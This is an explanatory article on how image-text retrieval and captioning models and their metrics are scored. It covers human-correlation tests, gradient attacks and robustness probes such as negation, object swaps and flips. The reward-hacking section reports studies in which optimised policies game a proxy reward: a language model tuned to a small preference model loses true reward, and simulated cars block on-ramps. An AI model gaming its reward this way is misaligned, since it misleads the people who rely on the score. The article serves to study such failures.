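# Testing the robustness of image-text retrieval and captioning models alongside their benchmark scores

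## How captioning and image-text retrieval models are scored

An image captioning model writes a sentence describing a picture. An image-text retrieval model searches a collection for the picture that best matches a sentence, or the sentence that best matches a picture. Photo search and automatic image descriptions for blind users depend on such models. Researchers compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of images with captions written by people. Retrieval is fairly simple to score because researchers can check whether the right item ranks near the top. Captions are harder to score because a picture has many good descriptions. Asking people to rate every new model's captions is slow and expensive, so researchers use automatic metrics instead.

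### Encoders and retrieval

Most retrieval models are cross-modal encoders, which map images and texts to vectors (lists of numbers) in one space so that a program can compute how similar an image and a text are. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained its image encoder and text encoder together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, in batches of 32,768 pairs. Each batch allows about a billion pairings of an image with a text, of which only 32,768 are real. Training pulls the vectors of the real pairs together and pushes the others apart.

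Two vectors are "together" here when they have a high cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between them. It equals the sum of their entry-by-entry products divided by the product of their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the entry-by-entry products add up to 24 and each length is 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Vectors at right angles have a similarity of 0, and opposite vectors have a similarity of −1. CLIP's vectors have more entries (512 in one common version), but the arithmetic is the same.

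The system encodes every image in the collection as a vector in advance, encodes the user's query when it arrives, and ranks the images from highest to lowest cosine similarity to the query. To find a text for an image, it ranks encoded texts by their similarity to the image. Successors such as *SigLIP 2* (2025) keep the two encoders. Some newer systems, such as *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), produce both kinds of vector with a single multimodal language model, but they still rank by comparing vectors.

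The usual score for such a ranking is Recall@k, the share of queries for which a correct item appears among the first k results. If four text queries each have one correct image, and the model ranks those images 1st, 3rd, 2nd and 7th, Recall@1 is 25%, Recall@5 is 75% and Recall@10 is 100%. An image query usually has several correct captions, and it counts as a success if any one of them is in the first k results. *When AUC Meets Generative Reconstruction* (2026) states this rule for k = 5.

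That makes the image-to-text direction easier. On COCO, a large set of everyday photographs with five captions each, *Recursive Inference Scaling* (2025) gives these figures for one SigLIP model:

| Direction | Recall@1 | Recall@5 | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image to text | 67.6% | 87.2% | 92.6% |
| Text to image | 50.3% | 74.7% | 82.6% |

Scores have risen quickly. On Flickr30k, a similar set of photographs from the website Flickr, *Let ViT Speak* (2026) lists a text-to-image Recall@1 of 66.9% for a large CLIP model and 85.3% for SigLIP 2.

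Some papers use "recall" in its older sense, the share of all correct items that the search found. *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP* (Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai, 2026) reports a Recall@1 of 10.1% for a small CLIP model on COCO. The score is low because each image has five correct captions, so a single result can find at most a fifth of them. The 50.5% in the paper's precision column matches the usual Recall@1.

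### Captioning models and caption metrics

A captioning model joins an image encoder to a language model. The encoder turns the picture into a sequence of vectors, a small network called the connector converts them to the format the language model uses for words, and the language model writes the caption one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. LLaVA-1.5, an open model that many experiments use, takes its image encoder from CLIP (*Counting Circuits*, 2026). Alibaba's Qwen3-VL has a SigLIP 2 encoder, and its connector compresses each two-by-two block of image features into one token (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). The same family of encoders can be used in the retrieval model, the captioning model and the metric used to score the captions.

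The older metrics don't use the image. They compare the new caption with reference captions that people wrote for the same image. The most widely used older metric designed for captioning is CIDEr (Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh, 2014). It reduces words to their stems, so that "fishes" and "fishing" both become "fish", and lists every run of one to four words. Each run's weight rises with its frequency in the caption and falls with the number of images whose references contain it. In a set of 5,000 images, a run found in the references for every image has a rarity factor of log(1), which is zero, while one found in the references for only 50 images has a factor of log(100), about 4.6. The weights form one vector per sentence for each run length. CIDEr is the average cosine similarity between the caption's vector and those of the references, averaged again over the four run lengths.

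The common implementation of CIDEr rescales the result, so published scores can exceed 100. In their survey *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs*, Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara (2025) give a score of 146.0 on COCO for BLIP-2, a captioning model. They also scored one human caption per image against the remaining human captions and got 87.6. CIDEr measures closeness to the typical wording, which a model fine-tuned on COCO learns very well, so the higher score doesn't show that BLIP-2 describes pictures better than people do.

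References also cost money to collect. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, proposed a reference-free metric, meaning one that needs only the image and the caption. It passes both through CLIP and computes

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cosine similarity, 0).

The maximum turns any negative similarity into zero, though Hessel and colleagues never observed one. The factor of 2.5 makes the scores easier to read without changing any ranking. It stretches the cosines they observed, which ran from about 0 to about 0.4, to a range of roughly 0 to 1.

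One example in Deguchi and colleagues' paper is a photo of two boys with skateboards. BLIP-2's caption, "two boys are skateboarding down a street with their skateboards", received a CLIPScore of 0.75, which is 2.5 times its cosine similarity of 0.30. The human caption, which mentions a passing bus, scored 0.793. Across the COCO test set, the averages were 0.739 for BLIP-2 and 0.759 for the human captions. With a larger CLIP model they were 0.613 and 0.639, so a CLIPScore is hard to interpret unless the paper names the encoder used.

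Three later reference-free metrics come up often, and Sarto and colleagues describe all of them:

- PAC-S keeps the cosine calculation but fine-tunes CLIP on cleaner image-caption pairs and extra synthetic ones.
- UMIC fine-tunes a different image-text model, UNITER, to tell real captions from deliberately faulty ones.
- FLEUR prompts LLaVA to rate the caption and then smooths the number it produces.

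### Checking a metric against people

Researchers usually justify a captioning metric by its human correlation, the agreement between the metric's scores and people's ratings over a fixed set of captions.

Two sets of human ratings, Flickr8k-Expert and Composite, appear in almost every paper. Flickr8k-Expert has 5,664 image-caption pairs, and three experts rated each pair from 1 (the caption is unrelated to the image) to 4 (it has no errors). Composite, as *DISCODE* (2025) describes it, has 3,995 images with three captions each, and raters scored the captions' relevance from 1 to 5.

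The usual measure of agreement is Kendall's tau, which looks only at order. Here are four invented captions:

| Caption | Human rating | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.80 |
| B | 3 | 0.65 |
| C | 2 | 0.72 |
| D | 1 | 0.50 |

Four captions make six pairs. The person and the metric agree on every pair except B–C, where the person prefers B and the metric scores C higher. Tau is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs, which here is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Perfect agreement gives 1, a fully reversed order gives −1, and random scores give a value near 0.

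Real ratings contain many ties because a four-point scale gives raters few values to choose from, and statisticians handle ties in more than one way. If the person had given B and C a 3 each, there would be five agreements, no disagreements and one tie. The variant tau-b would then be 0.91, and tau-c would be 0.94. Hessel and colleagues found that earlier papers had mixed the two.

They also found a bigger discrepancy in how papers handle the three expert ratings of a Flickr8k caption. Most papers treat the ratings as three separate data points, while others average them first. For SPICE, a metric that compares the objects and relations in two captions, averaging raised tau-c from 44.9 to 52.9 (papers usually multiply tau by 100). That increase is larger than most of the gaps between metrics, so comparing scores across papers needs some care.

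With separate ratings and tau-c, CLIPScore reached 51.2 on Flickr8k-Expert and 53.8 on Composite. Its tau-b was 34.4 on Flickr8k-CF, a larger set of yes-or-no judgements from crowd workers. CIDEr scored 43.9, 37.7 and 24.6 on the same three sets, even though it uses human references. Without ties, a score of 51.2, or a tau of 0.512, would mean that the metric and the raters order about 76 pairs in 100 the same way and 24 the opposite way.

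The survey by Sarto and colleagues puts the later metrics on the same scale:

| Metric | Needs references | Flickr8k-Expert (tau-c) | Composite (tau-c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | yes | 43.9 | 37.7 |
| CLIPScore | no | 51.2 | 53.8 |
| UMIC | no | 46.8 | 56.1 |
| PAC-S | no | 54.3 | 55.7 |
| FLEUR | no | 53.0 | 63.5 |

The order depends on the dataset. UMIC trails CLIPScore on one and beats it on the other.

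For a third test, Pascal-50S, Vedantam and colleagues formed 4,000 pairs of candidate captions and asked people which of the two was more similar to a human reference sentence, repeating the question with 48 references per pair. The raters did not see the image. A metric's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gives the higher score to the caption that most raters chose. CLIPScore's average accuracy was 80.7%. It was 99.3% when one caption belonged to a different picture, but 56.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance, when both were correct human captions.

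New metrics are still tested the same way. *Rigel* (2026) reports results on Composite and both Flickr8k sets. In *BEiTScore*, Gomes, Martins and Zerva (2026) reach a correlation of 60.2 on Flickr8k-Expert with a small model that processes image and caption together, though they consider such correlations insufficient on their own.

### Threat models and gradient attacks

All of these results are clean scores, measured on images and captions that nobody has altered to cause errors. An attacked score is the same measurement after someone has altered the images or captions by a stated method. Attacked scores are hard to interpret without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks by similar criteria.

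A simple example is enough for a usable threat model. A seller wants a product photo to come first whenever shoppers search for "running shoes". The seller can edit that photo but not other sellers' photos, and knows which public encoder the shop uses. The seller's task would be much harder without knowing the encoder.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's weights and can compute its gradients, which give the direction and rate at which an output changes as each pixel changes. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this access and typically has to submit inputs and observe the outputs. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical and treat white-box attacks mainly as a way to test the worst case. That worst case may be realistic for image-text models, because OpenAI published CLIP's weights and anyone can download them. Vassilev and colleagues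 also count adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence, as white-box.

For images, an attacker is usually limited by a perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to any pixel. Image files commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets every value move up or down by at most 8. The budget is meant to keep changes hard for a person to notice, but it is more convenient than realistic. A seller who pastes a written label across a photo exceeds the budget and probably has no reason to stay within it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used this kind of limit in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, but they already wanted better measures of how similar two images look to people.

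They also made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard white-box attack on images. The attacker picks a quantity to increase, such as the model's error, and repeats three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of that quantity with respect to every pixel.
2. Move each pixel a small fixed step in the direction that raises it.
3. Clip any pixel that has left the budget back to the edge of it.

The new image is clip(x + α · sign(gradient)), where x is the current image and α is the step size. For example, if a colour value starts at 100, the budget is 8, the step size is 2 and the gradient stays positive, the value goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The fifth step would take it to 110, so the attack clips it back to 108. An older method, the fast gradient sign method, takes one large step, so it needs less computation but is a weaker attack.

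Mądry and colleagues trusted PGD as a test because, on small image classifiers, restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of five images gave tightly clustered final error values. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. The conjecture has decent evidence behind it, but they said that rare, stronger attacks could exist. A failed PGD run shows only that the model withstood that run, with that budget and number of steps.

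The same procedure works on retrieval and captioning models once the attacker chooses a different quantity to increase. This can be the cosine similarity between the altered image and a chosen query for a retrieval model, or the probability of a sentence the attacker wants written for a captioning model. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the stated goal. Text needs other methods because words can't be altered by small numerical amounts, such as 8/255, as pixel values can. Attackers instead search through replacement words or tokens, usually with a limit on how many may change.

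## What correlation with human judgement measures and what it leaves out

Correlation with human judgement measures how well a metric agrees with people's ratings on average, over a sample of captions fixed in advance. It doesn't measure robustness, which is the metric's worst result over everything that an attacker, or a program searching for high scores, may submit. A metric can therefore correlate well with people's ratings and still give its highest scores to bad captions. Recall@k has the same limitation, since it averages over a fixed set of queries.

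### An average and a worst case

To compare the two, put the metric's scores and the human ratings on one scale by subtracting the mean from each and dividing by the standard deviation. A standardised score of 2 then lies two standard deviations above average. For n captions with metric scores m and human ratings h, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation is

r = (m₁h₁ + m₂h₂ + … + mₙhₙ) / n.

The worst case is

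W = the maximum of m(x) − h(x) over every x in A,

where A contains every caption that the threat model allows, and m(x) − h(x) is how far the metric overrates caption x.

If metric scores m and human scores h are standardised, each set has an average square of 1, so the average of (m − h)² equals 2(1 − r), where r is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.90 this average is 0.2, and over 10,000 captions the squared gaps add up to 2,000. A single caption could account for nearly all of that total, with a gap of almost 45 standard deviations. The correlation doesn't limit the gap for captions outside the sample, because their scores don't enter the formula.

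The same problem appears in a less extreme example. Suppose 10,000 captions have a correlation of 0.90, and ten typical ones are replaced with captions whose standardised scores are −2 from people and +5 from the metric. The products of the two scores originally add up to 9,000. Removing the ten old captions subtracts about 9, and the new ones add 10 × 5 × (−2) = −100, so the total falls to 8,891, or 0.889 per caption. The variance rises from 1 to 1.024 for the metric's scores and to 1.003 for the human ratings. The new correlation is 0.889 / √(1.024 × 1.003), or about 0.88.

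If the scores are roughly normal, the highest of 10,000 is usually a little below 4, so the ten new captions take the top ten places. Anyone who uses this metric to pick the ten best captions gets ten that people rank in the bottom 2 or 3 per cent.

Kendall's tau changes even less. Ten captions out of 10,000 appear in only 0.2% of all pairs. Even if the metric went from ordering all of those pairs correctly to ordering them all wrongly, tau would fall by 0.004.

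### How strong the correlations are

Captioning metrics generally have a correlation with human judgement below 0.90. In *Surveying the Landscape of Image Captioning Evaluation*, Berger, Stanovsky and colleagues (2025) reviewed 314 papers and found 71 automatic metrics, but the vast majority of the papers relied on five reference-based ones: BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE, CIDEr and SPICE. On four of the five sets of human ratings that the survey used to measure correlation, all five of these metrics had weaker correlations than every newer metric tested. Only 94 of the papers asked people to judge captions, and only six of those reported how well the judges agreed.

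One of the survey's rating sets, THumB, comes from an older study, *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning*, which shows how an average can hide a whole class of captions. Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2021) took 500 COCO images, each with one human caption and captions from four models. They rated every caption from 1 to 5 for precision (how accurate it is) and recall (how well it covers what matters in the picture), averaged the two, and subtracted small penalties for problems such as bad grammar.

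| Source of captions | Human rating | BLEU | CIDEr | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.56 | 26.2 | 111.5 | 0.791 |
| VinVL-large | 4.25 | 33.3 | 141.8 | 0.784 |
| VinVL-base | 4.21 | 32.3 | 138.4 | 0.779 |
| Unified-VLP | 4.06 | 31.6 | 128.5 | 0.771 |
| Up-Down | 3.88 | 28.4 | 110.7 | 0.746 |

All three metrics in the table ranked the four models in the right order, but five of the seven metrics in the study ranked the human captions last or second to last. CLIPScore ranked them first by a very small margin. In one photo, a broken fire hydrant sprays water over a street and makes a rainbow. The human caption, which mentions the rainbow, got a CIDEr score of 120.5, while a model's caption that leaves it out got 205.2.

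On the machine captions alone, CIDEr's correlation with the ratings was 0.33 and CLIPScore's was 0.32, so the two looked equally good. When Kasai and colleagues added the human captions, CIDEr's correlation fell to 0.23 and CLIPScore's stayed at 0.32. A researcher who had only the machine captions couldn't have seen this drop, because CIDEr's correlation depended on which captions were in the sample. Even the best metric in the survey by Berger and colleagues, a weighted combination of nine others, reached only 0.47 on THumB.

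Metrics for other kinds of generated text have a similar problem. *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy* (2025) cites earlier work in which no single metric performed best across all categories of error.

### Wrong captions that are easy to spot

Many captions in the standard rating sets don't belong to their image. Flickr8k-Expert, for instance, pairs photos with human-written captions, often from a different photo. A metric needs to detect these mismatches, but doing so is easy and accounts for most of the published correlations.

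Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, measured this by splitting Kendall's tau exactly into two parts:

tau = a × (2 × AUC − 1) + b × tau(rest).

AUC is the probability that the metric scores a caption with the lowest rating below a caption with a higher rating, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Tau(rest) is computed without the lowest-rated captions. The weights a and b depend on the rating set, not the metric. On Polaris, a newer set of ratings for captions from ten models, a is 0.45 and the best metric had an AUC of 0.967. Detecting the lowest-rated captions accounted for 0.45 × (2 × 0.967 − 1) = 0.42 of that metric's total tau of 0.605.

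| Rating set | Ratings at the lowest score | Share of the best metric's tau from detecting them |
|---|---|---|
| Composite | 28% | 61% |
| Polaris | 24% | 70% |
| Flickr8k-Expert | 58% | 86% |
| Flickr8k-CF | 88% | 97% |

The detection task is so easy that a program can do most of it without the image. On Polaris, Zhang and colleagues used only CLIP's text encoder to compare each caption with its closest human reference. This separated the captions whose only rating was the lowest one from all the others with an AUC of 0.98.

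When the lowest-rated captions were removed, CLIPScore correlated less with human ratings than BLEU-1, which does little more than count shared words, on all three of the newer rating sets. Correlations on the remaining captions are weak partly because the raters don't agree much about them. On Polaris, the tau between one person's rating and the average of the others was only 0.31.

An attacker has no reason to submit a caption about the wrong picture, so pairs in which both captions roughly fit the image matter more. On pairs of correct human captions, CLIPScore's accuracy was close to chance. Berger and colleagues also tested whether metrics gave machine captions higher scores after people had corrected them, as they should. CLIPScore did so in 80.8% of pairs, CIDEr in 54.3% and BLEU-4, no better than chance, in 49.8%.

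### Captions that nobody chose for their score

The captions in a rating set come from people or ordinary captioning models, and they weren't chosen for scoring highly on the metric. Captions that are selected for high scores, for example by training a captioning model to raise its CLIPScore, are a different kind of sample. A metric's score is the caption's quality plus an error, so selecting for the highest scores favours both good captions and captions with large positive errors. These errors can matter more as the selection gets stronger.

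A random sample of captions can miss a metric's rare failures. Suppose a metric gives one caption in a million a very high score it doesn't deserve. A random sample of 5,664 captions, the size of Flickr8k-Expert, has about a 0.6% chance of containing one. Someone who generates ten million captions and keeps the highest-scoring ones should expect to keep about ten such captions.

A metric's correlation with human judgement can break down without an attack, because captions change. In *CapArena*, Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025) collected more than 6,000 human votes on pairs of long, detailed captions from 14 recent models and from people. Leading models such as GPT-4o matched or beat the human captions, so the gap that THumB found in 2021 has closed for the best models. With ties counted as a third possible outcome, however, CLIPScore agreed with the voters on only 32.5% of pairs. A rule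 that always picks the longer caption agreed on 58.5%, and two human annotators agreed with each other on 68.3%.

Metrics trained on human ratings may also have test ratings in their training data. Zhang and colleagues found that the training set of one such metric, Pearl, contains 68.4% of the Polaris test ratings. Pearl's tau on Polaris (times 100) fell from 61.3 to 57.6 when it was retrained without the duplicates, which would move it from first place to twelfth. For another metric, DENEB, the duplicates made a difference of less than one point, so leaked ratings don't always inflate a score. The original papers for both metrics avoided testing on the overlapping set, and the problem arises when later work compares metrics across collections.

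### Rankings of a few systems

Researchers often care more about which model is better than about the quality of individual captions, so they also compute a system-level correlation between the models' average metric scores and their average human scores. Averaging over thousands of captions removes a lot of noise but leaves very few data points, one per model.

Hessel and colleagues reported system-level correlations of 0.59 and 0.63 for CLIPScore on 12 entries to a 2015 captioning contest, and raised the small number of entries as a concern. With 12 entries, the usual 95% confidence interval around 0.59 runs from about zero to 0.87. Kasai and colleagues had five systems and didn't report a system-level correlation because they considered it uninformative. Small samples affect text metrics too. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of such metrics, describes wide confidence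 intervals for correlations on summarisation.

The 14 models in Cheng and colleagues' study form 91 pairs. CLIPScore's tau of −0.451 means that it ranked 66 of those pairs in the opposite order from people and only 25 in the same order. METEOR, an older word-matching metric, did much better on single captions, with 57.6% agreement, but still got 19 of the 91 model pairs wrong because of systematic bias. Its estimates of how often each model wins were off by 8.2 percentage points on average, too high for some models and too low for others, and using more captions doesn't remove this bias. GPT-4o, prompted to choose the better caption with the help of a human reference, got only 7 pairs wrong.

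Even that result concerns 14 models whose developers, as far as anyone knows, weren't tuning them to score well with this judge. A system-level correlation is very weak evidence about a model that has been tuned to do so.

### Reward hacking

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying to raise a numerical reward, has a name for what happens when tuning goes wrong in this way: reward hacking. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define it in terms of correlation. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as a captioning model that chooses a sentence for each image. The true reward R is what the designers want, and the proxy reward R̃ is what they can compute. A base policy represents normal behaviour, before anyone optimises the proxy. The definition has two parts:

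- R̃ is a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation r with R over the situations and actions that the base policy produces.
- Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for R̃ earns less true reward, on average, than the base policy.

A good correlation between the proxy and the goal is part of the definition of reward hacking, so it can't be evidence that reward hacking is absent. A proxy that had never correlated with the goal would just be a bad measure. In the example with 10,000 captions, which fits the definition, the average human rating falls from about 0 for the base policy to −2 for a policy that writes only the metric's top ten captions.

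One of the paper's tests is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars are meant to reduce everyone's travel time. The proxy is average speed, which correlates with short travel times when the cars drive like people. When Laidlaw and colleagues optimised average speed, the cars learned to block the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway sped up, and the cars on the ramps stopped completely.

The test closest to captioning trained a language model to maximise its score from a small model of human preferences, and used the score from a larger preference model as the true reward. The true reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16, but it rose to 16.94 when the training also penalised outputs that were unlikely under the base policy.

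### When a correlation is enough

That last result suggests when a correlation can be trusted: when the captions stay close to the ones on which researchers measured it. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound. With both gains in standard deviations,

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

Here χ² (chi-squared divergence) measures how far the new policy's outputs have moved from the base policy's. If the new policy simply keeps a share s of the original captions, χ² is 1/s − 1. Keeping half gives 1, and keeping ten out of 10,000 gives 999. In the example, where r is 0.877 after the swap, the bound guarantees only that the top ten captions average no more than 11.7 standard deviations below the mean rating, which is too weak to be useful.

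The bound is more helpful for gentler selection. The following figures are for a metric with normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.90:

| Captions kept | Average metric score | Guaranteed average rating | Average rating if errors are normal too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| Top 10% | 1.76 | 0.50 | 1.58 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | −1.86 | 2.40 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | −11.57 | 3.03 |

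The correlation alone guarantees that the selected captions are better than average if at least about the top 4% are kept. For smaller fractions, the result depends on how the metric's errors are distributed. If the errors are normally distributed, stricter selection continues to yield better captions, even at very small fractions.

With heavy-tailed errors, where huge mistakes are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution, the correlation may not hold among items selected for their high scores. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes a weak case, in which the correlation among the selected items shrinks towards zero and further optimisation is useless, from a strong case, in which it turns negative and further optimisation does harm. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's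 law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) show that dependence between quality and error doesn't change the type of effect if neither has heavy tails. They also construct a heavy-tailed case in which over-optimisation occurs. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) puts the correlation needed to select the top 1% safely at 0.99995.

An ordinary correlation with human ratings can't show which case applies, because the largest errors are too rare to show up in a few thousand ratings. It is still good enough for many everyday uses. A researcher can use the metric to compare a decent number of models that nobody tuned to it, on captions like those in the rating set. A shop can use it to discard the worst tenth of its own automatic captions. But if the shop displays whichever seller's caption scores highest, the correlation is no longer a good reason to trust the metric, because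 sellers can keep rewriting their captions until they find one that it overrates.

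## Caption metrics on plausible errors and harmless changes

Caption metrics also fail on captions that weren't written to fool them. A metric can miss an error in meaning, scoring "three dogs" as highly as "two dogs" for a photo of two dogs. Adding "a photo of" to the start of a caption can also change its score, even though the meaning stays the same. A high correlation with human ratings is weak evidence against either failure, because most captions in the standard rating sets differ in much more than one detail.

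### Captions with one wrong detail

Ahmadi and Agrawal (2023), in *An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics*, tested CLIPScore, UMIC and PAC-S on captions that are mostly right. They used VQAv2, a dataset of questions about photographs with human answers. ALBEF, a question-answering model, answered the questions, and a language model turned each question and answer into a sentence such as "The color of the grass is brown." They counted an answer as right if at least three people had given it, and as wrong if nobody had.

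ALBEF's mistakes are fairly realistic. It usually answers a question about colour with a colour, often one that appears elsewhere in the photo. Across 179,297 captions, the average CLIPScore, rescaled to a range of 0 to 1, was 0.480 for right answers and 0.481 for wrong ones.

Those averages cover different questions, so Ahmadi and Agrawal also built 38,383 matched pairs. Each pair has one caption with ALBEF's wrong answer and one with the human answer to the same question. They measured word overlap within each pair with an F1 score, which is 1 if two captions share all their words and 0 if they share none. The average was 0.725, compared with 0.224 for pairs of correct and incorrect captions in Composite.

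CLIPScore failed to rank the correct caption higher in 46.3% of the pairs, UMIC in 46.0% and PAC-S in 46.8%, compared with 50% for random guessing. In a sample of 2,000 pairs, the majority of five workers chose the wrong caption 15.4% of the time.

An expert checked 100 of ALBEF's supposed mistakes and found that 10 of the captions were correct. Such labeling errors don't explain the metrics' poor results. If CLIPScore could only guess on a tenth of the pairs, those pairs would account for 5 points of its 46.3% error rate, and its error rate on the rest would still be 41.3/90, or about 46%.

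### What raises a score

To see what the metrics respond to, Ahmadi and Agrawal took 23,841 captions about colours, numbers, times and brands and replaced only the answer. These are the average rescaled scores:

| Answer in the caption | CLIPScore | UMIC | PAC-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.501 | 0.487 | 0.576 |
| Plausible but wrong | 0.474 | 0.242 | 0.527 |
| An object from the photo | 0.526 | 0.354 | 0.601 |
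| Random | 0.458 | 0.275 | 0.522 |

CLIPScore and PAC-S gave their highest average scores to nonsense captions that mention something in the photo. In one example, "The color of the grass is giraffe" got a CLIPScore of 0.736, while the correct caption, with "brown" instead of "giraffe", got 0.405. UMIC did much better on these nonsense captions than on ALBEF's mistakes, perhaps because ALBEF's mistakes more often fit something else in the photo.

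Mentioning more objects also raises CLIPScore. For captions of the form "There is a person and a sports ball", the average score rose from 0.449 with one object to 0.512 with two and 0.561 with three. Three-object captions still averaged 0.540 when their words were shuffled, higher than intact captions with two objects. UMIC scores hardly changed with the number of objects.

Object size also affects the scores. Naming a large object instead of a small one from the same photo raised the average CLIPScore from 0.396 to 0.434 but lowered the average UMIC score from 0.317 to 0.232. Ahmadi and Agrawal don't call these effects errors, because a caption that covers more of the picture may well be better.

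The tests of negation and word order have clearer right answers. CLIPScore failed to score the correct caption above its negated version in 41% of cases, UMIC in 44% and PAC-S in 42%. When the words were shuffled instead, CLIPScore failed in 34% of cases, UMIC in 9% and PAC-S apparently in 43%. UMIC probably did better on shuffled words because it was trained on deliberately faulty captions.

The encoders behind these metrics still struggle with negation. In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) report that CLIP-type models typically fail on queries such as "a plain blue shirt with no logos". They add that the usual retrieval scores can't reliably show whether a model has understood the negation.

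### Harmless changes that move the score

A harmless change can move a score further than a real error. Lee (2025), in *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models*, tested nine encoders on 40,000 COCO photos, first by rewording the captions and then by replacing one object, colour or number. Rewording moved the cosine similarity of a small CLIP model by an average of 0.008 in either direction. Replacing a number lowered it by only 0.004, and replacing an object lowered it by 0.037. The model scored the original caption higher in 95.5% of the object pairs but only 66.5% of the number pairs. When Lee reworded a caption and also changed a detail, the model's overall accuracy fell from 86.6% to 74.7%.

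Lee also found that the smaller SigLIP models scored slightly below chance, even when the caption named the wrong object. He attributes this to their training, which scores each image-text pair separately. The result is hard to reconcile with SigLIP's good retrieval scores on COCO, because a model can't find the right caption among thousands without telling objects apart. The test may have fed text to these models incorrectly.

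Agarwal, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?*, altered the photos as well. They chose photos with one main object, wrote captions such as "There is a dog", and scored them with CLIPScore, PAC-S, UMIC, FLEUR and a GPT-5 model prompted to rate each caption from 0 to 10. They made four kinds of change:

- **Flips:** They mirrored the photo from top to bottom or from left to right.
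- **Repositioning:** They cut out the object and pasted it elsewhere on the same background at the same size.
- **Rotation:** They turned the photo by up to 10 degrees.
- **Adjectives:** They added a word that the photo can't confirm, such as "expensive", and compared the result with a neutral caption.

They report each shift as 100 × (new score − old score) / old score, so a rise from 0.70 to 0.75 is a shift of about 7%. The median shifts on COCO were:

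| Change | CLIPScore | PAC-S | UMIC | FLEUR | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical flip | +6.9% | +7.0% | +6.8% | +6.6% | +6.8% |
| Object at bottom right instead of top left | +8.3% | +8.7% | +8.3% | +8.4% | +8.6% |
| 10-degree rotation | +5.1% | +4.4% | +4.6% | +4.8% | +4.4% |
| "American" | +1.2% | +1.0% | +0.9% | +0.8% | +0.8% |
| "African" | −7.0% | −6.3% | −5.8% | −5.2% | −5.4% |
| "Cheap" | +2.0% | +1.2% | +1.0% | +0.8% | +0.9% |
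| "Expensive" | −6.2% | −5.8% | −5.0% | −4.6% | −4.8% |

A metric could reasonably lower a caption's score for any adjective that the photo can't confirm, but it should lower the score equally for "American bed" and "African bed", because a photo of an ordinary bed confirms neither.

To check that the changes were harmless, three people judged each of 480 pairs. The majority found both versions acceptable in 97.3% of pairs and equally good in 96.6%. "Acceptable" included captions that were only partially correct, but excluding those changed the median shifts by at most 0.3 percentage points. There is less evidence for individual types of change, since a third of the pairs involved blurring, which was a control, and only 40 involved repositioning.

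Photos with one object and template captions are also easier to control than real data. Agarwal and colleagues therefore tested 200 photos with two to four prominent objects, and the spatial shifts went in the same direction as with one object. In 732 captions written by people, "African" still lowered CLIPScore by about 5%. On the photos from three standard rating sets, a vertical flip raised CLIPScore by about 7% but the GPT-5 rating by only about 3%.

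The direction of these effects is better supported than their size. It is surprising that an upside-down photo would raise all five scores by nearly the same amount. The paper's tables also contradict each other if they cover the same images on the same scale. The median CLIPScore never exceeds 0.621 when results are grouped by object size, but never falls below 0.826 when results on COCO are grouped by object category.

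### The risk of a ranking flip

Small shifts matter most when two captioning models have nearly the same score. Agarwal and colleagues define the risk of a ranking flip as the probability that a harmless change reverses the order of two models. They estimate it without choosing two real models:

risk = P(δ′ − δ > d).

Here d is the leading model's advantage, δ is the shift in that model's score, and δ′ is the shift in the other model's score. δ and δ′ are independent random draws from the shifts measured in the tests above.

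Suppose the models score 0.807 and 0.800, so d is 0.007, the gap the paper calls 0.7%. If a change adds 0.010 to the leader's score and 0.020 to the other's, the order reverses, but if it adds 0.060 to both, the order stays the same. The risk therefore depends on how much the shifts vary, and a large median shift doesn't necessarily make it high.

At this gap, the highest risk was 37%, for PAC-S with repositioned objects, compared with 36% for CLIPScore and 23% for GPT-5. For cultural and economic adjectives, the risk ranged from 7% to 16%.

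The 37% applies to one draw per model, roughly one image, so it isn't the chance that a whole leaderboard changes. If the difference between the two shifts is normally distributed around zero, a risk of 37% implies a standard deviation of about 0.021. Averaging over 100 images reduces that to 0.0021, so the chance that the difference exceeds 0.007 is about 1 in 2,000, and over thousands of images it is practically zero.

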